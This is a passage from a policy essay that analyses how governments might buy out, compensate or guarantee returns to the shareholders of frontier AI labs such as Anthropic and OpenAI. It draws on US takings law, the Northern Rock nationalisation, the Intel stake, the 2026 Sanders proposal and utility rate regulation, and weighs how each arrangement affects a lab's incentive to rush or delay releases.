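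Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the matched workplaces. The improvement began in the second year, as one would expect if new working methods took time to have an effect. Government inspectors on unannounced visits also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just reporting fewer of their injuries.

Managers told the researchers that the new owners collected more information about daily operations and sometimes accepted lower profits for the first two years. Injuries fell most at companies that had been under close scrutiny from stock market analysts or had many short-term shareholders. Leaving the stock market might have let managers invest for the longer term, though the researchers call this speculative. They found no improvement after buyouts of companies that were already private, but that sample was small.

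### Why the results differ, and how far they apply to AI

An employer pays for many of the injuries its workers suffer, through lost working time, lawsuits and fines. Cohn and colleagues cite an earlier estimate implying that the fall in injuries would raise a company's value by 1.2% to 1.6%. A nursing home can lose much less by providing poor care, because patients find it hard to judge quality and public programmes pay most of the bill. Gupta and colleagues found that official quality ratings fell only at homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare. An owner who wants more profit may therefore improve safety where accidents are expensive for the company and neglect it where other people bear the losses.

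An AI lab's models can harm its customers or other people. If a model deletes a customer's files, the lab will lose business, so a lab with a strong profit motive should want to fix the problem. But a model that helps someone make a weapon could harm millions of people who never bought anything from the lab. Full ownership might make a lab more careful about harm to customers but not nearly careful enough about harm to everyone else.

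Neither study shows that private equity itself caused all of these changes. Buyers choose which companies to take over, and a buyout changes a company's debts and managers as well as its owners' wish for profit. Debt may be especially important, because care deteriorated more at nursing homes with larger financial liabilities, and injuries seem to have fallen less where companies borrowed more. Anthropic's computing commitments could put similar pressure on its managers.

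The studies also measure harms that happen often enough to count. A nursing home chain can learn from hundreds of deaths, and an employer from thousands of injuries, but a frontier lab might have no warning before its first catastrophe. Every nursing home in the sample was run for profit, so the nursing home comparison is between two kinds of profit-seeking owner and gives no direct evidence on how a lab would behave if its investors received a fixed sum whatever happened.

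## Buying out the shareholders

Governments or the joint project could avoid having to replace Anthropic's profits by buying out its shareholders. If they paid the market price of about $1.75 trillion, shareholders would lose nothing, and the joint project could delay a release without reducing the value of anyone's investment.

In a voluntary buyout, governments make an offer and shareholders decide whether to sell. An acquirer usually pays a premium over the last share price, often 20% to 40%, to win over owners who expect the shares to rise. At a 30% premium, Anthropic would cost almost $2.3 trillion. The cofounders could probably use their majority of the votes to block a takeover, whatever the offer.

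In a compulsory buyout, the government takes the shares and pays compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets it take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation." Shareholders could sue for more money, but they probably could not stop the purchase if Congress had authorised it.

Governments could also buy a partial stake. Suppose they pay $350 billion for 20% of Anthropic and then give it a contract that rules out commercial work. The sellers would have their money, but the owners of the other 80% could still lose most of their $1.4 trillion, and the governments would lose most of what they had paid.

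A company can also donate a stake by issuing new shares to the government for free. This doesn't compensate the existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller fraction of the company.

### How a US court would set the price

In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court described market value as what a willing buyer would pay in cash to a willing seller. For a publicly traded company, the share price is the obvious starting point, but the date matters. Anthropic's fully diluted value was about $1.3 trillion at its low in late November and about $2.2 trillion on December 4. Courts normally use the value on the day the government takes the property, though a judge could consider several weeks of trading.

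Governments might try to pay less by taking only a lab's models and computers and leaving the company with its owners. When the government takes a building, American courts usually award the business inside nothing for lost customers, because it can reopen elsewhere. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The Court ruled five to four that the government owed the company compensation for the damage to its delivery routes, as well as rent for the plant.

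Those routes were part of the laundry's going-concern value, which is what a working business is worth beyond its buildings and equipment. Apart from its cash, most of Anthropic's valuation is going-concern value too. If governments took its models and banned it from training new ones, the company could not reopen elsewhere either. But *Kimball Laundry* covers only value that one owner can sell to another. A buyer would pay less for a lab whose researchers were likely to resign, and a judge could reduce the compensation for the same reason.

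*Miller* also limits what owners can claim. The government was building the Shasta Dam in California and took nearby land for a railway line it had to relocate. The dam had already pushed up local land prices. The Court held that if the project had probably included an owner's land from the start, the owner could not claim the increase in value that followed the government's commitment to build.

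Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion, and its shares rise by 40% when governments announce a joint project that will probably buy it. Under *Miller*, the owners would be entitled to about $100 billion, because the governments' own plan caused the $40 billion increase. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Court said that judges must also ignore any fall in value caused by the coming purchase, so governments could not threaten to take a lab, wait for its shares to drop and pay the lower price.

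A ban on private training would complicate both rules. The invented lab was worth $100 billion without a ban and only $10 billion with one. If governments adopted the ban and the buyout as a single plan, shareholders would argue that the ban was part of the project and that they should get the full $100 billion. If Congress had banned training for safety reasons years before anyone proposed a buyout, the government would have a much better case for paying $10 billion. Whether the ban counts as part of the project would probably affect the price more than the choice of valuation method.

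### When a ban would itself require compensation

Governments might ban private training but leave the labs with their owners. A regulation can reduce the value of property so much that American courts treat it as a taking, and the government then owes compensation. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), a regulation is automatically a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. Otherwise, judges consider how much value the owner lost, whether the regulation upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure.

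These three questions come from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). New York had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court decided the city owed them nothing, partly because they could still run the station and earn a reasonable return.

Under a training ban, a lab could similarly keep its cash and go on selling its existing models, so a court would be unlikely to find a total loss. Judges also disagree about whether the automatic rule covers anything besides land. Musser describes a case about tobacco formulas in which one judge applied the rule to trade secrets and another would not.

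Shareholders might lose in court even after a 90% fall in value. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking, although the owner said it had cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. Anthropic's shareholders would also find it hard to argue that a ban had upset their reasonable expectations, since the company's prospectus warned them about government action.

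The closest precedent may be a 1942 order that closed American gold mines so that miners and equipment would move to metals the war effort needed. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), noting that the government had never occupied or used the mines. A ban that stopped everyone from training frontier models would be much like that order. MacAskill's proposal is more open to challenge because the governments would reserve that training for a project they own and profit from.

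Compensation is also more likely if governments demand a lab's models or training methods. AI companies rely mainly on trade secret law to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Musser notes that the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in 1984. He advises legislators to let companies claim compensation through arbitration, which would make courts less likely to strike down the whole law or question the amount. However, the government may owe nothing if it acts in an emergency.

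### How an assumption can reduce the price to nothing

Britain nationalised the mortgage bank Northern Rock in February 2008 and paid its shareholders nothing, although the shares had last traded at about 90p. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing, which became unavailable in 2007. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and the Bank of England kept Northern Rock open with roughly £25 billion in loans.

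Parliament promised compensation and left the amount to an independent valuer. But the law required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support and would provide no more. The compensation rules also required the valuer to assume that the bank could not continue in business and was already in administration, a British insolvency procedure. A bank in that position would have had to sell its assets quickly to repay its lenders. The valuer concluded that nothing would have been left for the shareholders.

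The shareholders argued that the bank's assets exceeded its debts and that it had needed only temporary help. British judges upheld the assumptions, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint. The government's reasoning resembles that in *Miller*, which was that owners should not profit from value that public money has created.

Similar instructions could reduce the price of an AI lab to nothing. A valuer who had to assume that nobody would invest in OpenAI again might conclude that the company would soon run out of money. Anthropic's shares could be worthless too if the valuer assumed that a training ban was in force and the company still had to honour all its computing contracts.

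The American government would find it harder to impose such assumptions, because courts have the final say on just compensation. In 1888 Congress decided to acquire a lock and dam on the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania and ordered that the price exclude the owner's right to charge tolls. The Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that Congress had no power to exclude that right. A frontier lab could make the same argument, particularly if, unlike Northern Rock, it had never depended on public support.

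A lab that accepted a rescue would be in a weaker position. In 2008 the US government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. A federal judge found in 2015 that the government had no legal authority to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because they would have lost everything in a bankruptcy. An appeals court later dismissed the claim, ruling that only the company could have brought it.

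### What a buyout would cost

The US government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year and borrowed about $1.8 trillion of it. Buying Anthropic at $1.75 trillion would roughly double that year's borrowing. If MacAskill's nine founding members split the price in proportion to their votes, the United States would pay $910 billion and its eight allies a combined $840 billion.

The table adds OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking. The last column assumes that governments borrow the whole price at 4.5% a year.

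| Purchase | Price | Share of US federal spending in 2025 | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at $1.75 trillion | $1.75 trillion | 25% | $79 billion |
| Anthropic with a 30% premium | $2.28 trillion | 33% | $102 billion |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $3.0 trillion | 43% | $135 billion |
| Both with a 30% premium | $3.9 trillion | 56% | $176 billion |

Google DeepMind is missing because it has no share price. Alphabet would want payment for the lab and probably also for any damage to its search and cloud businesses. American courts award similar compensation when the government takes part of a property and makes the rest less valuable.

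Interest on the Anthropic purchase would be $79 billion a year, less than half the $175 billion fee that would replace the same value. Governments can borrow at about 4.5% because lenders trust them to repay, while shareholders want 10% to hold a risky AI company. But a buyout passes the risk to taxpayers, who would still owe the full $1.75 trillion if the lab turned out to be worth a tenth of that. They would also take over the lab's computing commitments.

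In return, the governments would own Anthropic's cash and its future profits. If they ran the company as an ordinary business, those profits might eventually repay the purchase price. But governments that meant to slow the lab down at dangerous moments would be paying for some profits they didn't intend to earn.

### Paying in bonds or later

Governments could give shareholders bonds instead of cash. When Britain nationalised its railways in 1948, the owners received government-guaranteed stock that paid 3% a year. Issuing bonds to shareholders means the government doesn't need to find outside lenders for the whole sum at once, although many shareholders would probably sell their bonds.

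Shareholders receive full value only if the bonds pay the interest rate that investors require. A bond with a face value of $100 that pays $3 a year forever is worth only $60 if investors require a 5% return. In the United States, shareholders who received such bonds in a compulsory buyout could sue for the difference.

Part of the price could also depend on what happens after the sale. Companies that disagree about the value of an unproven product sometimes use contingent value rights, which pay the former shareholders extra if the product succeeds. When the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene's shareholders rights that would pay $9 each if regulators approved three medicines by set dates. One approval came 36 days late, so the rights paid nothing. Investors sued, accusing the company of delaying the approval on purpose.

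Similar deadlines for an AI model would be dangerous, since a few weeks of extra testing could cost investors billions of dollars. A right that paid out after ten years without a serious accident would avoid this problem. But if investors required a return of 10% a year, a right worth $500 billion today would have to pay almost $1.3 trillion in ten years. It would also do little to make the lab careful, because its holders would no longer control the company.

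The joint project could instead give the owners its own shares, which would leave them with a financial interest in its profits.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the American government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion (Quartz, 2026). About $5.7 billion of the price came from grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from other awards (Particle.news, *Trump Says He Should Have Sought a Bigger U.S. Stake in Intel*). The government also received a five-year right to buy about 5% more at $20 a share.

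The government got its Intel shares in exchange for $11.1 billion of public funding that it had already promised or paid to the company. President Trump therefore says the shares were free, a claim Fortune (2025) reported along with criticism from Republicans who called the deal a betrayal of free markets. The government would have spent the money anyway, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* points out that the purchase needed no new money from Congress. Intel's other shareholders, however, gave up a tenth of the company in exchange for money they had expected it to receive as grants.

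The government could hardly repeat this with a frontier lab. Intel was struggling and wanted its grants, while the leading labs have no comparable public funding that officials could convert into shares. The $8.9 billion paid for the Intel shares would buy about half of one percent of Anthropic. Semafor quotes Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, who also points to the labs' high valuations. He thinks AI companies probably won't pay dividends for a very long time, so the government might have to sell its shares to get any money from them.

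### The proposals of 2026

American politicians spent much of 2026 debating public ownership of AI companies, but most of the proposals would take shares from investors without paying for them. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take 50% of the largest AI companies' stock through a one-time tax and place it in a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% yearly dividend could pay every American more than $1,000.

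Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and have a say in how the technology develops. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI services, data centres or advanced robotics. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days. Alphabet would then have to split its AI work from the rest of Google, which might give Google DeepMind its own share price.

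In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, law professor Ilya Somin argues that Sanders's plan violates the Fifth Amendment because the government would take private property without compensation. He says taking half of a company is as much a seizure as taking half of a house, even if the government calls it a tax. Otherwise, Congress could take anyone's home as a tax payable in land. Somin also thinks government control of AI would concentrate power in politicians' hands.

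Defenders of the bill could reply that Congress has very broad power to tax, and that the Supreme Court said in 2013 that taxes are not takings. The Court has not decided whether that covers a tax that companies can pay only in voting shares. Somin accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear, but thinks this proposal is plainly a taking.

Sanders took the idea from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah considers their version a good beginning but worries that it would bring in little money, since the companies rarely pay dividends and selling shares would gradually use up the stake. He thinks the government should seek a "golden share", which would let it veto certain decisions. It already has one in U.S. Steel.

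Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors when he announced it, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If investors came to expect it to pass, the share price would fall before any vote. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, half of Anthropic is worth $875 billion, so even a 10% chance of losing it would cost shareholders almost $88 billion in expected value. A low contract fee would then look slightly better to them, because their alternative would be worse.

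In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a much smaller stake, 5% of its shares, then worth $42.6 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of public stakes with the administration in early 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. OpenAI presents such a stake as a way to share the gains from AI with the public.

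The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* suggests a less generous reading, that the 5% is protection against a much larger loss. This is plausible, since giving up 5% would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing half to Sanders's tax by about ten percentage points.

Anthropic has made no such offer. In July, Freifeld and Alper of Reuters quoted an unnamed source who said the company and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic declined to comment. A policy framework it published in June does list national wealth funds and shared ownership among possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). The framework does not commit Anthropic to giving up anything now.

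Trump has shown interest in a government stake in AI companies but has been vague about it. In June he said that Americans could become partners in the companies and that it "would be a beautiful thing." In an interview on September 28 he ruled out nationalising the labs. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

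Trump's latest remarks concern Nvidia, which makes AI chips. On November 24 he said he had considered a government stake in the company and that it was "probably not too late," though he had made no proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia* (2026). White House officials have since told Semafor that his interest is serious, according to Faisal's *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (2026). Nobody has said how large the stake would be or how the government would pay for it.

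None of these proposals would buy a whole lab or compensate investors for a ban on commercial work. They also face opposition from people close to the president. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warns that public ownership would bring companies and the government too close together and could lead to Chinese-style social control.

### What happens to caution after the sale

Once shareholders have sold at a fixed price, they gain nothing from an early release, just like the owners of a lab that earns a fixed sum. The governments would then be tempted to hurry, because they would own the profits. If they borrowed $1.75 trillion to buy Anthropic, the $79 billion of annual interest would give finance ministers a reason to keep selling its products. Member governments could reduce this pressure by paying the interest out of general taxation and agreeing in the treaty that the project need not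 earn it back.

The period before the sale may be more dangerous. Suppose investors expect governments to buy a lab in a year at its market price. If the lab develops its next model carefully, it will be worth $100 billion. If it hurries, buyers will think it is worth $130 billion, but there is a 30% chance that a hidden flaw will ruin the business a few years later.

Owners who meant to keep the lab would choose the careful route, because the hurried lab is worth only $91 billion on average. Owners who expected to sell would hurry and collect $130 billion, and the governments would bear the loss if the flaw appeared. The governments could not rely on *Miller*, since the extra $30 billion comes from the lab's own work and has nothing to do with their project.

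Governments could remove this reward by basing the price on the shares' earlier value. They might offer the average share price over the six months before they first announced the plan, plus interest. Progress after the announcement would then not raise the payment. Shareholders could agree to this in a voluntary sale, but in a compulsory one they could insist on the shares' value on the day the government took them, if that was higher.

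Another possibility is to pay shareholders now for an option to buy their shares later at today's price. This would be expensive because Anthropic's share price moves so much. If its yearly volatility were 60%, a one-year option would cost about a quarter of the share price under the standard option-pricing formula, or more than $400 billion for the whole company.

The governments could also hold back part of the price long enough for any hidden flaw to appear. In the example, they would have to hold back about 77% of it, with interest, to remove all the gain from hurrying. If they held back half, the hurried lab's owners would still receive about $110 billion on average, compared with $100 billion for the careful lab's owners.

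Labs might also race to be the one that governments buy. If governments paid the leader its full market value and every other lab only faced a ban, the second-place lab could lose 90% of its value. Governments could offer all the leading labs the same terms, which would cost at least $3 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI alone. Choosing a lab by its safety record would cost less but give labs a reason to hide their accidents.

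Too low a price can also encourage a lab to rush. Investors who feared being treated like Northern Rock's shareholders would want the lab to earn as much as possible, and pay it out to them, before the government took over. A clear promise of fair compensation would reduce that fear, and basing the price on the lab's value at an earlier date would keep the promise from rewarding a race.

### What happens to the staff

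A buyout would make many of a lab's researchers rich on the day the deal closed. At Anthropic's offer price, employees' equity averaged about $47 million per person. If governments paid cash for all of the employees' equity, the staff could afford to leave immediately, and those who stayed would no longer gain when the lab did well.

Companies that take over technology firms usually pay for some employee shares in instalments to encourage staff to stay. Employees typically earn their shares over several years, and the buyer can replace those they have not yet earned with cash paid only if they stay. If half of the average holding at Anthropic were unearned, employees would receive an average of about $6 million a year each for four years. In a compulsory buyout, governments would have to pay at once for the shares that staff already owned.

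Instalments of this kind reward people for staying, whatever the quality of their work. The project could make some of the money depend on the lab's safety record over the next ten years. This should have more effect than a similar right for outside shareholders, because researchers can influence whether a model is safe. But it could tempt them to hide a mistake that threatened everyone's pay. Governments might protect or even reward people who report problems early, and let the whole team lose money only if it hid something.

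### Governments as both owners and regulators

A government that owns shares in a lab loses money when it makes the lab slow down. If the United States held 5% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury about $6 billion. If it held the 50% of Anthropic that Sanders proposes, the same percentage fall would cost $87.5 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observes that even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that OpenAI's offer would give officials a vested interest in deciding whether to limit the release of its models.

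Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that the government could not remain neutral. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes his list of the government's other roles: it buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them, and can sue or subsidise them.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that governments regulate publicly owned organizations more leniently. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public facilities broke environmental and health rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Those facilities were mostly local bodies under state or federal supervision, so regulators were more lenient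 even without a share in the profits.

The conflict may be less serious than it appears, because the government already takes 21% of corporate profit in tax. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who describes the corporate tax as a partnership between the state and the company. A 5% stake would add to the financial interest that the government already has in the companies it regulates. Voters would also blame the government for a disaster at a company it owned, which might make officials more careful than private shareholders, or might make them reluctant to admit that anything had gone wrong.

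Governments can put the shares in a separate body so that different people regulate the lab and manage the investment. Britain, for example, gave the bank shares it acquired in the financial crisis to a new company, UK Financial Investments. Sanders's commission would also be separate from the existing regulators, but it would have to promote both public safety and the fund's financial health, and its members would have to weigh one against the other whenever a delay would cost the fund money. A golden share would avoid that trade-off because it carries a veto but almost no claim on profit.

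Even with a separate body, the money would remain part of the national budget, and finance ministries would notice if its value fell. MacAskill's joint project has the same conflict, because its member governments would share the profits and also decide when it should pause. They could give the power to order a pause to an inspectorate with a guaranteed budget, whose staff held no shares and did not report to the finance ministries.

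## Guaranteeing investors a return

Governments could let shareholders keep a lab and promise them an income, so that nobody would have to raise $1.75 trillion at once. A guaranteed return is a promise that investors will earn either a minimum or a fixed amount, whatever the lab's results. These two promises are very different, and both differ from the returns that regulators allow electricity companies.

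With a fixed return, investors receive a set sum each year and the governments keep anything the lab earns above that. A guaranteed minimum tops up the investors' income in bad years and lets them keep all or most of the profit in good ones. A regulated return is a percentage of the money the company has invested in approved assets.

Suppose a lab has $50 billion of approved assets and the governments promise its investors 10%, or $5 billion a year. If the lab would otherwise earn nothing, its investors get $5 billion under all three arrangements. If it earns $20 billion, they still get $5 billion under a fixed or regulated return, but $20 billion under a guaranteed minimum. If the lab buys another $50 billion of approved chips, only the regulated return rises, to $10 billion.

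### A fixed return for the railways

In December 1917, eight months after entering the First World War, the United States took control of most of its railways. The companies kept their property, but the government ran the trains and collected the fares. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) set out what the owners would receive.

Each company could receive up to its average yearly operating income for the three years to June 1917, called the "standard return". Any income above that belonged to the United States. The company needed the president's approval to raise its regular dividend. If it paid for improvements that the president had ordered or approved, its return rose by a reasonable percentage of their cost. An owner who disputed the amount could go to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims, and could receive up to 90% of the government's estimate in the meantime.

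The three years included part of a boom. The industry's operating income rose from $679 million in the year ending June 1915 to $1,058 million in 1916, as the Allies' war orders increased rail traffic. An average over a period that ended a year earlier would have given the owners less.

The same formula would give Anthropic's shareholders nothing, because the company made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 and was unprofitable before that. The act made an exception when "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made a company's past earnings a plainly unfair guide, and the president could then agree on a different sum. A frontier lab would need that exception, and the two sides would have to negotiate the amount without a formula.

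The railways went back to their owners in March 1920, and the act required the government to return them in substantially as good repair as when it took them over. Governments could take over a lab's work for a limited time on similar terms. A five-year interruption would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $660 billion. Governments could make up for that by paying a fixed return of $175 billion a year for five years, or $875 billion in total. But unlike a well-maintained locomotive after two years, a lab's models would be badly outdated after five, so the owners would also want the right to use the joint project's newer models, or more money.

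### A guaranteed minimum for a mining company

MP Materials runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. Its main product is NdPr, a mixture of two metals used in powerful magnets. Chinese competition had kept the price of NdPr low, and in July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to protect the company from low prices for ten years.

When the market price of NdPr is below $110 a kilogram, about twice the price at the time of the deal, the department pays MP Materials the difference. When the price is higher, MP Materials keeps the whole gain until its new magnet factory is fully running, and then gives the department 30% of it. *Concentrating Risk Without Promoting Resilience* (Deese, Khan and Reese, 2026) describes these terms and estimates their cost. The factory is also guaranteed earnings of at least $140 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, and this minimum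 rises annually (MP Materials, *Form 10-K*, 2026). The department takes the first $30 million above the minimum and half of anything beyond that (Kannan, Handler and Lange, *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, 2025).

For the last three months of 2025, MP Materials (2026) reported $51.0 million of income from the price guarantee, almost as much as its $52.7 million of revenue. Deese and colleagues estimate that the deal will cost the government between $0.9 billion and $2.7 billion in total, depending largely on future prices. Their central estimate of $1.5 billion is about 30% of the company's stock market value before the deal. Support worth the same share of Anthropic's value would cost more than $500 billion.

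Investors welcomed the agreement. Kannan and colleagues report that the share price rose from $30 to $63 in two weeks. Apple also invested $500 million in that time, but Deese and colleagues link the rise mainly to the government's support, above all the price floor.

MP Materials gave up its sales to China but could keep selling to everyone else, and the government wanted it to grow. A lab with an exclusive contract would have little commercial profit to keep, so a guaranteed minimum would amount to a fixed return. A guaranteed minimum makes sense only if the lab keeps some of its business or receives part of the project's profits.

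Guaranteeing a return could also be expensive for reasons outside the governments' control. Deese and colleagues point out that China can still flood the market with cheap NdPr and leave the US government to pay the difference. Similarly, if Chinese or open-source developers gave away models nearly as good as the contracted lab's, the governments would have to replace the lab's lost profit.

### A regulated return for electricity companies

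Many American electricity companies have a local monopoly, and state regulators set their prices. The regulator estimates the company's costs, adds a return on its investment in power lines and other equipment, and chooses prices that should bring in the total:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (approved capital × allowed return)

Depreciation repays the cost of equipment as it wears out, and approved capital falls by the same amount. Lenders receive interest on the capital they supply, while shareholders earn a higher rate on theirs. That higher rate averaged 9.84% for electricity companies in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). At that rate, a company whose shareholders have supplied $1 billion would aim for a profit of about $98 million a year.

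The company may earn less than this if its costs exceed the regulator's estimate. Regulators can also lower the rate. California reduced the allowed return of Pacific Gas & Electric, its largest electricity company, from 10.28% to 9.98%, according to Energy Connects' *California Cuts PG&E’s and Edison’s Profits for Grid Investments*. In March 2026 the state cut a smaller company's return to 9.75% after a decade at 10%. S&P Global (2026) links that decision to concern about household bills.

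Anthropic's investors might consider 9.84% a fair rate, because Damodaran assumes in his valuation that they require 9.74%, and a regulated return would be safer than the company's commercial profits. The investors would argue much more about what the governments counted as capital.

### Ten percent of what?

Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before it went public, and a 10% return on that is roughly $14 billion a year. A 10% return on a market value of $1.75 trillion is $175 billion a year. The table shows the return on other bases.

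| Base | Amount | Yearly payment at 10% | Share of the $175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised, less cash still in the bank | About $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Money raised before the flotation | $141 billion | $14 billion | 8% |
| Money raised, including the flotation | $259 billion | $26 billion | 15% |
| Market value | $1.75 trillion | $175 billion | 100% |

A strict utility regulator would probably choose a base close to the smallest, since cash in the bank doesn't serve customers. Shareholders would want the largest base, which would make the payment about 175 times as large as the smallest would. By comparison, even a generous regulator would be unlikely to raise the allowed return from 10% to 15%.

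In the 1920s, American railways fought over how to value the property on which they earned a return. When Congress gave the railways back to their owners, it allowed them a "fair return" on the value of their property. A railway that earned more than 6% had to put half of the excess into a reserve and hand over the rest to help weaker lines, according to vLex's *Esch-Cummings Transportation Act 41 Stat. 456 (1920)*. The St. Louis & O'Fallon Railway challenged an order to do so, and in 1929 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favour because officials had not considered what the line would cost to rebuild at current prices. Prices had risen, so using the rebuilding cost made the railway's profits a smaller percentage of its value. An AI lab would want its models valued at what it originally spent, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that last year's model is cheaper to reproduce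 than it was to develop.

Using market value as the base would also be circular, because a share price depends on the income investors expect, and the regulator would be using that price to set the income. The Supreme Court made this point about gas prices in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944).

Suppose governments promise investors 10% a year on a lab's market value, and investors trust the promise enough to accept a 5% return. A $100 share would pay $10 a year, so investors would bid it up to $200. If governments then recalculated the payment from the new market value, the share would pay $20 and its price would rise to $400. The rise in MP Materials' shares shows how fast investors respond to a government promise. To avoid driving up the price this way, governments would have to base the payment on the lab's market value at a date before anyone expected the guarantee,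 as they would in a buyout.

### Which investors would accept

A return on the $259 billion raised would come to about $1.44 a share each year. Someone who bought at the $83 offer price would earn 1.7% a year, while Menlo Ventures, which paid less than a tenth of that price, would earn more than 17%. Despite its higher return, Menlo would have no more reason to accept than the later buyer, because it could sell its shares at the same market price.

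If investors accept a 5% return because governments are paying, $26 billion a year is worth $520 billion, or 30% of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation. This is much better than ordinary contract fees, and it would satisfy the participation condition if a ban on outside training had already cut the company's value by more than 70%. Without such a ban, shareholders would want a fixed return worth the full valuation, which at 5% is $87.5 billion a year. Promising that much permanently would be nearly the same as buying out the shareholders with bonds.

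Pension funds and insurers might like to own a lab that paid a steady income. Venture capital firms and employees with options generally want growth, but they could sell to the pension funds if the price was high enough. A guaranteed minimum return would please both groups if the lab could keep its commercial business, because the guarantee could only add to their returns.

OpenAI's owners would probably accept a smaller base than Anthropic's owners would, since OpenAI is short of money. A guaranteed income would also help OpenAI borrow. For example, when MP Materials announced its deal with the Defense Department, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed to lend it $1 billion for its new factory.

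### Haste and gambling

A fixed return removes investors' reward for releasing a model early, but also their losses if the model fails. According to Financial History (2024), the official in charge of the railways during the war told railway managers to suspend loyalty to their own companies and serve the national system. A lab's managers could likewise follow the joint project's safety rules without costing their shareholders anything. But if the managers were careless, the shareholders would have no financial reason to replace them.

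A guaranteed minimum encourages a lab to gamble. In the release-or-test example, a minimum of $70 billion nearly doubled the lab's expected gain from releasing early, from $6.7 billion to $12.3 billion. Governments could reduce this effect by taking part of the profit above the minimum, as the Defense Department does with MP Materials' factory. If they took half, the gain from releasing early would fall to about $6.2 billion, slightly less than for a lab with no guarantee. They could eliminate the gain completely only by taking all the profit above the minimum, which would turn the guarantee into a fixed return.

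### A reason to buy more computing

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated company has a reason to buy too much equipment if its allowed return is higher than the return its investors require. Each purchase then adds to shareholders' wealth:

extra yearly profit = extra approved capital × (allowed return − required return)

Suppose the regulator allows a 10% return and investors require 8%. If the company spends another $10 billion on equipment, its shareholders gain $200 million a year more than they require, even if the equipment is barely useful. Shareholders would gain nothing if the company spent the money on salaries, because customers would only repay the cost.

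Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, found this pattern in a large set of American regulators' decisions. Regulators allowed returns well above several measures of the cost of capital, and when the allowed return was one percentage point higher, companies owned 2–4% more capital. They estimate that customers overpay by an average of $7 billion a year. PowerLines (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on energy bills, similarly complains that regulators reward capital spending but not efficient operation.

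An AI lab's equipment is mostly computing hardware. An unnecessary power line only makes electricity more expensive, but additional chips could let the lab train a more powerful model before anyone knows how to control it. The lab would earn the same return if it used the chips for safety tests instead, and it would earn no return on safety researchers' salaries.

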